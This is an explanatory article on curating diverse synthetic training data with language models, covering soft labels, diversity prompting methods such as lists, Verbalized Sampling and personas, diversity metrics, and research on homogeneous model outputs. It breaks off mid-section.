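# Using language models to build diverse training data for instruction tuning and subjective labelling

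## What does it mean to curate training data for diversity?

Curating training data for diversity means gathering and choosing examples that cover the range of answers people would give, not just the most common one. Until a few years ago, people wrote most of the examples used to turn a raw language model into a usable assistant. Models now write many of them. Training examples and labels that come from a model are called synthetic data, which is cheap and works well where one good answer is enough. Requests on which competent people differ, such as a question about how to live or a request to judge whether a remark is offensive, are harder. Some researchers have proposed that a language model could supply the range of answers to such requests by itself.

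### How a model learns to answer

Developers build a chat model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting base model continues text and does little else. For example, given the question "What is the capital of France?", it may produce more questions about other capitals (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). In instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, developers train the base model on pairs of instructions and answers until it replies that the capital is Paris.

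Instruction tuning uses the same next-token objective as pretraining, but developers usually calculate the loss only on the answers. Suppose the training data contains several answers to one question, with answer *y* making up a share *q*(*y*) of them, and the model gives that answer probability *p*(*y*). Training lowers the cross-entropy, −Σ *q*(*y*) log *p*(*y*), which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. If half the answers to a question in the dataset are "yes", training therefore pushes the model towards answering "yes" half of the time, even if people at large would answer differently. In practice this is only a tendency, because the model also generalises from other questions.

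Preference tuning usually follows, using judgements about which of two answers is better as training data. In the standard version, developers fit a reward model that gives each answer a score *r* and sets the probability that a judge prefers answer *i* to answer *j* at 1/(1 + e^−(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ)). They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. Direct preference optimization, as *Large Language Models* (2026) explains, trains on the preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. A single score per answer cannot represent two groups of judges with opposite tastes. For this reason, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that preference methods fit an average person and treat variation around that average as noise.

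### Labels where people disagree

Other training data consists of labels. In annotation, people attach these labels to items, for example by marking a comment as offensive or harmless. Projects often collect several labels per item and keep the majority choice as the "gold" label. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, accepts this for questions like whether an image contains a bird, but rejects it for questions like whether a comment is toxic. Labelling toxicity is a subjective task, which Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, define as one where people hold diverse valid beliefs about the correct label.

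*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) lists ambiguous items, divergent interpretations and simple mistakes as causes of disagreement between annotators. Plank's term "human label variation" covers disagreement that is plausible because views differ or more than one answer is right, and excludes errors such as slips of attention. The labels alone often do not show whether a disagreement is plausible variation or error. *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of the field by Xu and Jurgens (2026), cites a study of four language tasks in which annotators gave inconsistent responses about a quarter of the time. Some of the spread in any set of labels is therefore noise, even when the question really does divide people.

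A soft label represents the distribution of annotators' judgments. If 14 of 20 annotators call a comment offensive and the rest call it harmless, the majority label is "offensive" and the soft label is 0.7 offensive, 0.3 harmless. A model trained on soft labels learns to predict that distribution.

Whether the split is desirable depends on the dataset's purpose. Röttger and colleagues distinguish two purposes that dataset builders tend to confuse. In prescriptive annotation, the builder picks one belief, writes it into guidelines and asks annotators to apply it. A company that enforces a content policy needs this kind of data. In descriptive annotation, the builder asks annotators what they themselves think, and the dataset works like a very detailed survey.

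Röttger and colleagues tested the contrast on 60 annotators, whom they assigned at random to three groups of 20. Every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not:

| Group | Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Whether the annotator personally feels the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | Whether the post meets the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
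| Control | The prescriptive question with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The control group matters most for interpreting the results because asking about "criteria" had no effect by itself, and annotators without detailed guidelines fell back on their own views. If a dataset's builder never chose between the two purposes, the dataset probably contains a good deal of undeclared opinion.

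*Personas with Attitudes* (Fröhling, Demartini and Assenmacher, 2024) applies the same distinction between prescriptive and descriptive projects to labels that models produce. Only a descriptive project has a reason to ask a model for many different judgements of one item. In a prescriptive project, variety among the labels is a defect because it shows that the guidelines are unclear or that someone misapplied them.

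### Generate, measure, select, train

Curation can be divided into four steps: generate candidate texts or labels, measure how varied they are, select which to keep, and train on the selection. The statement "It's good to be a hard worker" can go through all four steps in two different ways. It comes from *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020), a dataset of 292,000 "rules of thumb" about everyday conduct. Paid crowd workers wrote the rules, which focus on the norms of English-speaking North America.

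When a question such as "Is it good to be a hard worker?" is used as an open-ended instruction, a developer can generate diverse responses by prompting a model for many opinions on both sides. Hayati, Lee and colleagues (2023) did this with OpenAI's GPT-4 in *How Far Can We Extract Diverse Perspectives from Large Language Models?* In the published examples, the opinions that agree cite productivity, self-esteem and resilience, while those that disagree cite burnout, lost family time and lost peace of mind.

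Measuring usually begins with embedding similarity. Software turns each text into a vector of numbers, and the cosine between two vectors is near 1 when the texts mean much the same. Such scores have a blind spot, which *We Need to Measure Data Diversity in NLP* (2025) points out: they show how alike the items in a dataset are and give no sign of what is missing from it. The hard-worker example shows how this can happen. GPT-4's three printed objections all concern what hard work costs the worker. The human opinions that Hayati and colleagues print beside them also include burnout, but add that working smart can beat working hard and that the value of hard work depends on the context. Comparing GPT-4's objections with one another would never turn up those two. (A handful of sentences is an illustration, of course, and no evidence of a general pattern.)

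When selecting opinions, the developer removes near-duplicates and opinions that nobody would defend, and decides whether to include as many objections as endorsements, or fewer. The developer can then use the same opinions for training in either of two ways. Pairing the instruction with each opinion separately should give a model whose answers differ from one run to the next. Merging the opinions into one answer that lays out all of them should give a model that presents the whole debate every time.

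The statement can also be an item to be rated. Forbes and colleagues asked annotators to estimate, on a five-point scale, how many people would agree with each rule. *Annotation Imputation to Individualize Predictions* (2023) lists the points as "almost no one", "occasional", "controversial", "common" and "universal". Because the question is about other people, an annotator who dislikes hard work can still answer "common", so ratings on this scale vary less with personal conviction than answers to "Do you agree?" would. A model's ratings can be compared with the human ratings only if the model is given the same question.

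To generate ratings, the developer gives a model the same item repeatedly. Sampling alone produces some variation, and the developer can get more through persona prompting, which means asking the model to answer as a described person, such as a retired nurse of 70. The developer then measures the spread of the ratings, ideally against the spread of human ratings for the same item. Selection includes deciding how many personas of each kind take part, which is easy to overlook. If one of 20 ratings is "controversial", 12 are "common" and seven are "universal", the training label is 0.05, 0.60 and 0.35 on those three points and zero on the others. A different mix of personas would have produced a different label.

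### Three things "diverse" can mean

The example so far does not specify what the selection is meant to achieve. Dataset builders often do not specify this either. *Measure Dataset Diversity, Don't Just Claim It* (2024) found no consensus on what diversity means for datasets, and many claims of diversity without a definition. For opinions and judgements, "diversity" can refer to at least three properties. Sorensen and colleagues drew the underlying distinctions for model behaviour, and these distinctions apply equally well to training data.

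Coverage is the share of the views people hold that appear at least once in the set. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, calculate it as the number of human-supported views that the model produced, divided by the total number of human-supported views. They pair it with validity, which divides the same count by the number of views the model produced. Without validity as a check, anyone could raise coverage by generating more views, including ones that nobody holds. Sorensen and colleagues call the corresponding goal for a model Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of opinions that a public finds acceptable.

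Distributional fidelity is how closely the proportions of views in the data match the proportions among people. A common measure is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of proportions. This equals the fraction of generated opinions that would have to change for the proportions to match.

Group fidelity is how closely the views generated for a named group match what members of that group say. It matters for persona prompting, where each generated opinion comes with a description of the person who supposedly holds it.

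These properties come apart even in a tiny case. Imagine a population in which 90% agree that it is good to be a hard worker and 10% disagree. Half the population is under 40, and all the disagreement is there: 80% of the younger half agree, and everyone in the older half does. A model writes ten opinions, five for each age group. (All the figures are invented.)

| Ten generated opinions | Sides covered | Distance, whole population | Distance, under 40 | Distance, 40 and over |
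|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five older people agree, five younger people disagree | 2 of 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| All ten agree | 1 of 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Nine agree, one younger person disagrees | 2 of 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nine agree, one older person disagrees | 2 of 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The even split covers both sides, but it badly misstates the population's proportions and exaggerates a mild difference between the generations. Ten identical endorsements omit one view entirely, yet they come closer to the true proportions. A split of nine to one gets both coverage and proportions right, but the data can still attribute the dissent to the wrong people. Wu and Bodhwani give a starker example, in which 80% of one group and 20% of another equally large group favour an option, and a model swaps the two figures. The overall total is still exactly right, but the figure for each group is off by 60 percentage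 points.

Coverage also depends on how finely one distinguishes between views. For example, five objections that are all about burnout cover the "disagree" side but leave out most of the reasons for disagreeing. Readers also need to know which population the 90% refers to before they can interpret any of the figures in the table.

The intended use of the data determines which properties matter. Training data for an assistant that lays out a debate needs coverage and validity, while exact proportions matter less. Soft labels need distributional fidelity because they represent proportions. Data that names groups also needs group fidelity, or a model trained on it will attribute opinions to people who do not hold them.

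### Where the proposal comes from

Hayati and colleagues, in a paper first released in 2023 and formally published in 2024, tested how many distinct opinions a model could produce on one statement. They suggested that the method could help curate data for two kinds of open-ended work, producing varied outputs for instruction tuning and labels for subjective tasks, but they trained no model on such data. They also noted that they had not compared the generated opinions with the distribution of opinion in the real world, and recommended using surveys or polls to do so. Sorensen and colleagues cited an early version of the paper when they suggested, but did not test, a related idea in which a developer would collect many answers from a model and then train a model to synthesize them.

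Language models are appealing largely because human annotation is expensive. Röttger and colleagues estimate that capturing a representative spread of beliefs takes dozens or hundreds of annotators per item. At 100 annotators each, the rules of thumb in Social Chemistry would need more than 29 million ratings. Forbes and colleagues collected 365,000 sets of ratings, little more than one per rule, which is too few to show how opinion divides on most of the rules. Lambert reports that synthetic data has largely won out for instruction tuning, because strong models now write better answers than most people can supply at scale. However, that judgement concerns the quality of individual answers, and a large set of excellent answers can still all express the same view.

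Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, notes that patterns over-represented in pretraining text become over-represented in a model's output, and Sorensen and colleagues present evidence that the later stages of training may narrow the range of answers further. Critics use three similar-sounding terms for what can go wrong. Homogenisation means that content is less varied than what people would produce for the same request. Mode collapse means that a single model tends to return its few most typical answers when many are valid. Model collapse is the loss of rare content, and later of quality, when developers repeatedly train models on model output.

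Lambert thinks that developers can largely avoid model collapse by mixing in human data, using several different models as sources, and filtering out duplicates and poor answers. He attributes collapse mostly to models training on their own unfiltered, repetitive output. A set of opinions from one model, with no human answers mixed in, is close to that case, and filtering can't add views that the model didn't produce.

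## How are many different opinions drawn out of one language model?

Asking a model the same question repeatedly, the obvious way to get many opinions from it, often produces answers that barely differ, even though the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 kept answering "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city.

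The usual remedy for low variety is to raise the temperature, which flattens the token probabilities so that unlikely tokens come up more often. Banayeeanzade and colleagues studied 14 models and found two reasons why this recovers so little variety. The models put most of their probability on a few acceptable tokens, and they rank many other acceptable tokens far down, among nonsense. A higher temperature therefore lets in nonsense along with the rare good answers, and cutting off the low-ranked tokens removes both.

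The loss of variety also grows with the length of the answer. Suppose an answer has *m* points at which more than one token would be acceptable. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions about how probabilities fall with rank, that if temperature sampling keeps nearly all its output valid, it effectively uses at most about 2^−*m* of the valid answers. With ten such points, that is roughly one in a thousand. Researchers who want varied opinions have therefore mostly changed the request rather than the temperature.

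### Stance, criteria, reason

Hayati and colleagues based their prompt on the way a good debater often picks a frame, such as teamwork or creativity, and argues from it. The prompt presents a statement and asks the model for as many opinions as possible from different people. Each opinion must have a stance (agree or disagree), a few words or short phrases naming the criteria behind it, and a reason. The main version also includes one example, which gives ten opinions on a different statement, five agreeing and five disagreeing.

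For one test statement, "You are expected to do what you are told," GPT-4 generated one agreeing opinion with the criteria obedience, authority and respect. Its reason was that obeying authority shows respect and helps maintain order. A disagreeing opinion had the criteria creativity and innovation, and its reason was that constant obedience stifles both.

To find out whether the criteria helped, Hayati and colleagues ran the same prompt without them. They turned each reason into an embedding and averaged the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) over all pairs of reasons for a statement. A higher score means more varied reasons. These are the scores on 500 statements from Social Chemistry 101:

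| Model | Worked examples | Without criteria | With criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1 | 0.195 | 0.267 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1 | 0.266 | 0.319 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1 | 0.287 | 0.310 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1 | 0.315 | 0.320 |
| GPT-4 | 1 | 0.388 | 0.392 |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 0.318 | 0.289 |

Criteria helped the weak models considerably but barely helped GPT-4. Without a worked example, criteria made GPT-4's reasons less varied, perhaps because nothing in the prompt showed the model what "criteria" meant. Adding a worked example had a much larger effect on GPT-4 than adding criteria, raising its score from 0.318 to 0.388 even when the prompt didn't use criteria. With five examples, however, the models stuck more closely to the examples and the scores fell.

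Human judges only sometimes found opinions more diverse when they were written with criteria. Hayati and colleagues showed crowdworkers pairs of opinion sets from GPT-3.5 and asked which set was more diverse. On social norms, the workers chose the set written with criteria for 58% of statements when the opinions agreed with the statement and 60% when they disagreed. On claims from Change My View, a debating forum on Reddit, the figures were 37% and 53%.

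### Asking until the ideas run out

Hayati and colleagues then tested how many different opinions a model could produce, using a method they call step-by-step recall prompting. They dropped the worked example and asked for a single opinion. They put that opinion back into the prompt as a template and asked for opinions from two people, then five, then eight, and so on up to 20, keeping the earlier opinions in the prompt. In the printed example, the first opinion agrees with the statement "It's okay to have privacy" on the grounds of personal boundaries and autonomy. The model then adds a disagreeing opinion, that a lack of privacy can promote transparency and build trust.

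Differently worded opinions can rest on the same value, so the researchers counted criteria instead of sentences. They had GPT-4 sort the criteria for each statement into clusters of near-synonyms, so that "joy" and "happiness" would count as one criterion. Two people checked 1,159 of these clusters and accepted 81% of them on average. One rejected cluster grouped "distractions" with "concentration".

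The number of clusters varied widely between tasks:

| Material | Request | Median clusters | Highest count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social norms | Agree / disagree | 8 / 7 | 17 / 16 |
| Change My View claims | Agree / disagree | 7 / 7 | 17 / 14 |
| Implicit hate speech | Hateful / not hateful | 4 / 5 | 14 / 16 |
| Unfinished moral stories | Continue the story | 20 | 47 |

(A count can exceed the number of opinions because one opinion may have several criteria.)

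Hayati and colleagues conclude that a model produces more perspectives on more subjective tasks, and that labelling hate speech is less subjective than judging social norms. The table supports this only in part. All 20 story continuations were pooled, whereas the 20 opinions on a social norm were split between two sides, usually ten each. The two sides together have roughly 15 clusters, which is not so far from 20.

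The low count for hate speech is harder to dismiss, but it measures how many reasons GPT-4 found, and people may disagree more or less than that. GPT-4 also wrote uneven numbers of opinions for the two labels on 37.5% of the hate-speech items, compared with 0.5% of the social norms. The experiment also did not find a ceiling for every task. For stories, the researchers expected that asking for more than 20 continuations would produce more clusters.

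### Three crowdworkers against GPT-4

For a human comparison, Hayati and colleagues paid crowdworkers to write opinions on 100 of the social norms and all 67 Change My View claims. Each worker had to give at least three reasons for agreeing and three for disagreeing, whatever they personally thought, and could earn a bonus for more. GPT-4 then extracted criteria from the human opinions and clustered them in the same way as its own. The average counts per statement were:

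| Statements and side | Crowdworkers | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Social norms, agree | 9.17 | 8.14 |
| Social norms, disagree | 10.04 | 7.91 |
| Change My View, agree | 10.56 | 7.86 |
| Change My View, disagree | 11.00 | 8.30 |

The same paper also reports that one person tends to produce fewer clusters than GPT-4, and that two people match it. This seems to contradict the table, where humans are ahead in every row, but the number of participants probably explains the difference. Sixty workers covered the 100 social norms and 42 covered the 67 claims, with each worker given five statements, so each statement had about three workers. The table's averages therefore appear to pool three people, while the other finding counts workers singly or in pairs.

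Much of GPT-4's advantage over a single worker may come from writing more reasons. A worker could stop after three reasons per side, while GPT-4 usually wrote about ten. Three workers together wrote at least nine, close to GPT-4's number, and their reasons formed somewhat more clusters than GPT-4's.

The method of counting is another weakness. GPT-4 wrote criteria alongside its own opinions but inferred the workers' criteria from their finished sentences, and Hayati and colleagues acknowledge that this may have biased the human criteria towards GPT-4's usual wording. Even so, by their measure GPT-4's frequent criteria matched the workers' only 46% of the time for agreeing opinions and 40% for disagreeing ones. When disagreeing, the workers cited personal growth most often, while the models tended to cite freedom and autonomy. The cluster counts don't measure coverage, because two sets can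 have the same number of clusters but largely different contents.

The workers were also not a diverse group. All lived in one of five English-speaking countries, 81 of the 102 participants listed were white, and 78 had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification. Some of their answers didn't support the stance they were given for. One Change My View claim is that parents are virtually always at fault when a child struggles in grade school. The three human reasons printed for *agreeing* with it cite poverty, undiagnosed learning disabilities and natural differences between children, all of which are reasons to disagree.

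The study also lacks the comparison with survey data mentioned earlier, and its models are old. Still, it gives fair evidence that a 2023-era model could list about as many distinct reasons as a few paid workers writing a similar number of sentences, which was not obvious at the time.

### Lists

Hayati and colleagues' prompts ask for several opinions at once, except for the opening request in recall prompting. In *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, Troshin, Saparina and colleagues call this approach enumeration. They distinguish it from parallel sampling, where each answer comes from a separate run, and from iterative sampling, where the model writes one answer at a time, given the earlier ones. Recall prompting mixes enumeration with iteration. In both enumeration and iterative sampling, the model can avoid repeating itself because the earlier answers are still in its context.

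Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, measured how much this helps. They collected 50 answers per question from each of 18 open models, using real open-ended requests from chatbot users. Their score adds up the quality ratings of all the distinct answers and divides the sum by the highest total that 50 answers could reach. This stops a model from scoring well with 50 different pieces of rubbish. For a model picked at random, the results were:

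| Request | Distinct answers out of 50 | Average quality (scale to 10) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer per run | 13.7 | 4.9 | 9.9% |
| Two different answers per run | 18.3 | 4.5 | 13.2% |
| All the answers the model can think of | 27.8 | 3.7 | 18.1% |

Simply asking the model to list all its answers doubled the number of distinct ones. However, the answers were shorter and lower in quality, and quality kept falling as a list went on. Developers who build training data from long lists should therefore expect to discard more of the later items.

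The study also found that no model was best for every question. The best single model, a version of OLMo 2 with only a billion parameters, scored 23.8%, but choosing the best model separately for each question would have scored 33.0%. Liu and colleagues trained a router, a small program that predicts from the question which model to use, which scored 26.3%. Larger and newer models did not always give more varied answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, tested in the same way, scored about 21%, with better answers but fewer distinct ones.

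### Asking for probabilities

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known refinement of the list, a method of the same name meant to remedy mode collapse. The user prompts the model to sample, say, five responses from its full distribution and to give each a numerical probability. In a variant, the user requests only responses with a probability below 0.10, to get unusual ones.

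The method comes with a theory of why chat models repeat themselves. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. Zhang and colleagues argue that the people who judge answers for preference tuning share this tendency, and call it typicality bias. They use a base model's probability for an answer, *b*(*y*), as a measure of how typical it is, and write the reward as

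*r*(*y*) = *u*(*y*) + α log *b*(*y*),

where *u*(*y*) is the answer's real usefulness and α is the strength of the bias. Preference tuning usually maximises reward while penalising the model, with strength β, for moving away from the base model. Solving that problem gives a tuned model whose probabilities are proportional to

*b*(*y*)^γ · e^(*u*(*y*)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

If two answers are equally useful, the second factor cancels and only the exponent matters. Any positive α makes γ larger than 1, which increases the more typical answer's lead. As a hypothetical example, suppose a base model gives two equally useful answers probabilities of 60% and 40%, and γ is 6. The tuned model would then give them about 92% and 8%.

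To check that α is positive, Zhang and colleagues used 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public set of human ratings. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and were rated equally correct. Raters still tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, and the estimate of α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model. This is good evidence that raters prefer typical text, but weaker evidence that the preference is a bias, because the more typical of two equally correct answers may be clearer and therefore more useful.

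One of the paper's own experiments suggests that typicality bias can't be the whole cause of mode collapse either. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems from Tulu 3, a family of models with a public version from each stage of training. The base model scored 45.4%. With an ordinary prompt, the score fell to 20.8% after instruction tuning and 10.8% after preference tuning. Most of the loss therefore happened before training used any preference data. *Sample What You Say* (2026) accordingly lists typicality bias as one of several proposed causes.

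Zhang and colleagues think that changing the request gets around mode collapse, whatever its cause. A collapsed model asked for one joke returns its most typical joke, but if it is asked for a list of jokes with probabilities, it returns the most typical list, which should resemble the spread of jokes in its pretraining data. With this second kind of request, called Verbalized Sampling, the Tulu model kept about two thirds of the base model's variety after preference tuning, compared with about a quarter under the ordinary prompt.

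Across poems, stories and jokes, the method raised diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times the level of direct requests. When people judged the outputs, a plain list brought nearly all of the gain for jokes, about a third of it for poems and very little for stories. The judges rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), with these averages:

| Task | One at a time | Plain list | Verbalized Sampling |
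|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Zhang and colleagues also used the method to generate training data. They had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 competition-style maths problems with each kind of prompt, had another model solve them, and fine-tuned three small models on the results. Average accuracy on three maths benchmarks was 32.8% before fine-tuning, 30.6% after training on problems requested one at a time, 34.3% with problems from plain lists, 36.1% with basic Verbalized Sampling and 37.5% with a multi-turn version. This is encouraging for synthetic data in general. However, each problem has a right answer, so the experiment tested variety among questions and leaves open whether a model gains anything from varied answers to one question.

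### A plain list does about as well

Liu and colleagues left Verbalized Sampling out of their main experiments because it did no better overall than a plain request for all possible answers. They published the comparison in an appendix. These are the scores for 200 answers each to a set of open-ended requests, with the instruction placed either in the user's message or in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions:

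| Model | Placement | Plain list | With probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | User's message | 26.1% | 23.8% |
| Llama 8B | System prompt | 24.6% | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o | User's message | 24.8% | 19.6% |
| GPT-4o | System prompt | 16.9% | 17.5% |

Asking for probabilities brought a small gain when the instruction was in the system prompt, where Zhang and colleagues had put it. But for both models, requesting a plain list in the user's message worked best. On simple questions with a fixed set of answers, such as naming the days of the week, Llama did slightly better with probabilities and GPT-4o did slightly worse.

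Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gacha Decoding*, similarly found that plain lists often beat every existing method they tried on newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They collected up to 512 responses per prompt, and suspect that earlier studies underrated lists by collecting only about 8 to 32 and by not tuning the list length. That seems plausible, since Zhang and colleagues asked for only five items at a time in their creative-writing tests. For someone collecting hundreds of opinions, a plain list with a tuned length is the sensible starting point.

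The probabilities a model states could be poor soft labels for opinions, because they may reflect how often people voice a view online, which can be very different from how many people hold it. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states with probabilities, the averages over ten trials came close to how often each state appears in a large web corpus. Models may also fail to produce answers in the proportions they state, as the title of *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) indicates. *Sample What You Say* adds that restoring diversity is no substitute for matching a particular distribution.

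### Personas and languages

Persona prompting puts a different description of a person in each request, whereas a list relies on the model to generate the differences. In Geng and colleagues' chat tests with Claude Opus 4.8, randomly drawn personas produced more variety than Verbalized Sampling but less than lists.

Random personas may resemble one another, so Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Homogeneity*, studied how to choose a set that is as varied as possible. They convert each persona description into an embedding and compare two selection methods. The first spreads the chosen personas evenly, so that every persona in the pool is close to a chosen one. The second maximises the smallest distance between any two chosen personas. In an extension of the second method, a language model repeatedly rewrites personas to make them more isolated, and the program keeps the rewrites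 that succeed.

Personas from that rewriting process were tested on the Alternative Uses Task, a creativity test that asks for unusual uses of an everyday object such as a tin can. They made the answers 78.8% more diverse than a prompt with no persona did, and 98.5% of the answers were still valid. On open-ended chat requests, the same personas nearly doubled the separation between answers compared with random personas.

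The drawback of choosing personas to be as far apart as possible is that they are unusual. Moon and colleagues report that 59% of the persona pool lay within a fixed distance of a chosen persona when the set was random, but only 0.5% did when the set was chosen from the same pool to be as far apart as possible. Such a set may produce views that nobody else would mention, which helps coverage, but it would be a poor source of soft labels because its members represent very few people. Differences between personas' answers also don't show that each persona answers like the people it describes.

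Banayeeanzade and colleagues list multilingual prompting among the prompting methods for diversity. It varies the language instead of the speaker. The developer asks the same question in several languages and pools the answers, hoping that text in each language carries different assumptions.

### Attributes and dice

Other methods vary the content of the answer directly. In *Intent Factored Generation*, the model first samples a few keywords or a summary at a high temperature, which encourages unusual ideas, and then writes the full answer around them at a lower temperature. *SimpleStrat* borrows stratified sampling, a statistical method that divides a population into groups and draws from each. It reports up to five times the coverage on questions with many correct answers.

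Gacha Decoding, Geng and colleagues' own method, makes all the random choices outside the model. The model first names the decisions that will shape the answer, without making them. For each decision in turn, it lists the plausible options given the earlier picks, and an ordinary random-number generator picks one. The model then writes an answer that fits all the picks.

For the claim that it's good to be a hard worker, the decisions might be the stance, whose interests count, and what kind of reason to give. If the random picks are "disagree" and "the worker's colleagues", the next list of reasons might include unfair pressure on everyone else to keep up, which is not among GPT-4's printed objections. (This example is invented; Geng and colleagues tested chat requests, fiction, image descriptions and proteins, but no contested opinions.) Four decisions with five options each allow 625 plans,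 far more than a model could usefully put in one list.

On chat requests with Claude Opus 4.8, this procedure produced 7.1 times as much diversity as repeated sampling at 256 answers per prompt, counting only answers of comparable quality. About 55 of its answers were as varied as 256 from plain lists. The advantage grew with more capable models, which follow the procedure better, while repeated sampling from those models became less varied. The chat diversity scores came from embeddings, so part of the gain could be in wording or style rather than substance.

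The dice also give every option on a list the same chance, so a fringe objection would come up as often as one that half the population shares. That may be an advantage when training an assistant to lay out a debate, but anyone who wanted soft labels would have to weight the dice using data about people.

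## How is diversity measured, and how alike are the texts that models produce?

The four common measures of variety in generated opinions all compare the texts in a set with one another.

The simplest is mean pairwise distance, which Hayati and colleagues used to score GPT-4's reasons. For *n* texts, where *s*ᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity of texts *i* and *j*, the formula is

*D* = [2 / (*n*(*n* − 1))] · Σ (1 − *s*ᵢⱼ), summed over all pairs with *i* < *j*.

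Hayati and colleagues also counted clusters of ideas, but a count ignores how big the clusters are. If 99 opinions about hard work mention burnout and one mentions family life, the count is two, the same as for an even split.

The effective number of ideas takes the sizes into account. If *p*ₖ is the share of texts in cluster *k*, the effective number is

exp(−Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ),

which is the exponential of the Shannon entropy of the shares. Ten equally common ideas have an effective number of ten, while the lopsided set of 100 opinions has an effective number of only 1.06.

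Friedman and Dieng's Vendi Score applies the same formula without sorting the texts into clusters. It takes the *n*-by-*n* table of cosine similarities, with ones on the diagonal, and divides every entry by *n*. The eigenvalues of the resulting matrix add up to one, so they can replace the shares *p*ₖ. Roughly, each eigenvalue measures how much of the set lies along one independent direction of meaning. The score runs from 1, when all the texts are identical, to *n*, when every pair of texts has a similarity of zero.

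### A worked example

For example, a set of four opinions on whether it is good to be a hard worker might contain three identical opinions and one unrelated to them. If identical opinions have a similarity of 1 and unrelated ones a similarity of 0, three of the six pairs have a distance of 1 and the other three a distance of 0, so the mean distance is 0.5. The similarity table divided by four has eigenvalues of 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0. Their entropy is 0.562, so the Vendi Score is exp(0.562), or about 1.75.

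If the opinions instead form two identical pairs, four of the six distances are 1 and the mean is 0.67. The eigenvalues are then 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, which gives a Vendi Score of 2. The table adds a third set, in which all four ideas differ but any two have a similarity of 0.7:

| Four opinions | Mean distance | Clusters | Effective number | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three identical, one unrelated | 0.50 | 2 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
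| Two identical pairs | 0.67 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Four different ideas, similarity 0.7 | 0.30 | 4 | 4 | 2.18 |

The third set is the most realistic, because opinions about one statement share a subject and much of their vocabulary. Yet its mean distance is the smallest in the table, lower even than that of a set in which three opinions are identical. The four different ideas have the highest Vendi Score, but that score is only a little above two.

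None of these measures shows whether anyone holds the views. NovelSum and G-Vendi, which researchers designed for choosing instruction-tuning data, don't show this either. Replacing one of the three identical opinions in the first set with "Hard work is bad because it frightens the moon" would raise every score in that set's row. Measuring coverage, validity or distributional fidelity requires a set of human opinions for comparison.

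### The Artificial Hivemind

In the influential paper *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used embedding similarity to measure how alike models' responses are. They collected 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to chatbots. They selected 100, had people confirm that each allowed many different answers, and sampled 50 responses per request from each of more than 70 models. The paper describes 25 of the models in detail.

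They first compared each model's responses to the same request. The average similarity between responses was above 0.8 for 79% of the combinations of model and request, and above 0.9 for about 44%. For comparison, pairs of responses to different requests had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2.

Different models also gave similar responses, with average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o reached 0.81, and both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

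In another test, Jiang and colleagues pooled the 1,250 responses that 25 models gave to each request and picked out the 50 most similar. These came from about eight different models on average, whereas all 50 would have come from one model if every model had its own distinct way of answering.

These findings matter for synthetic data because developers often mix models to get more varied examples, as Lambert recommends. Jiang and colleagues warn that mixing models may add less variety than developers expect. They do not establish the cause, but mention shared data and contamination by synthetic text as possible explanations.

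They also tried min-p, a sampling rule that adjusts its cut-off for unlikely tokens based on the model's confidence, at a high temperature. Even then, 81% of response pairs had a similarity above 0.7, and 61% had one above 0.8. They concluded that developers need to fix the problem during training.

### How similar are different ideas?

A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without knowing how similar two answers are when they express different ideas. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that Jiang and colleagues made the comparison far too easy by using responses to different requests as the baseline. Two such responses might be a blurb for an invented religion and an account of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Two answers to the same request will nearly always be more similar than these, whoever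 writes them.

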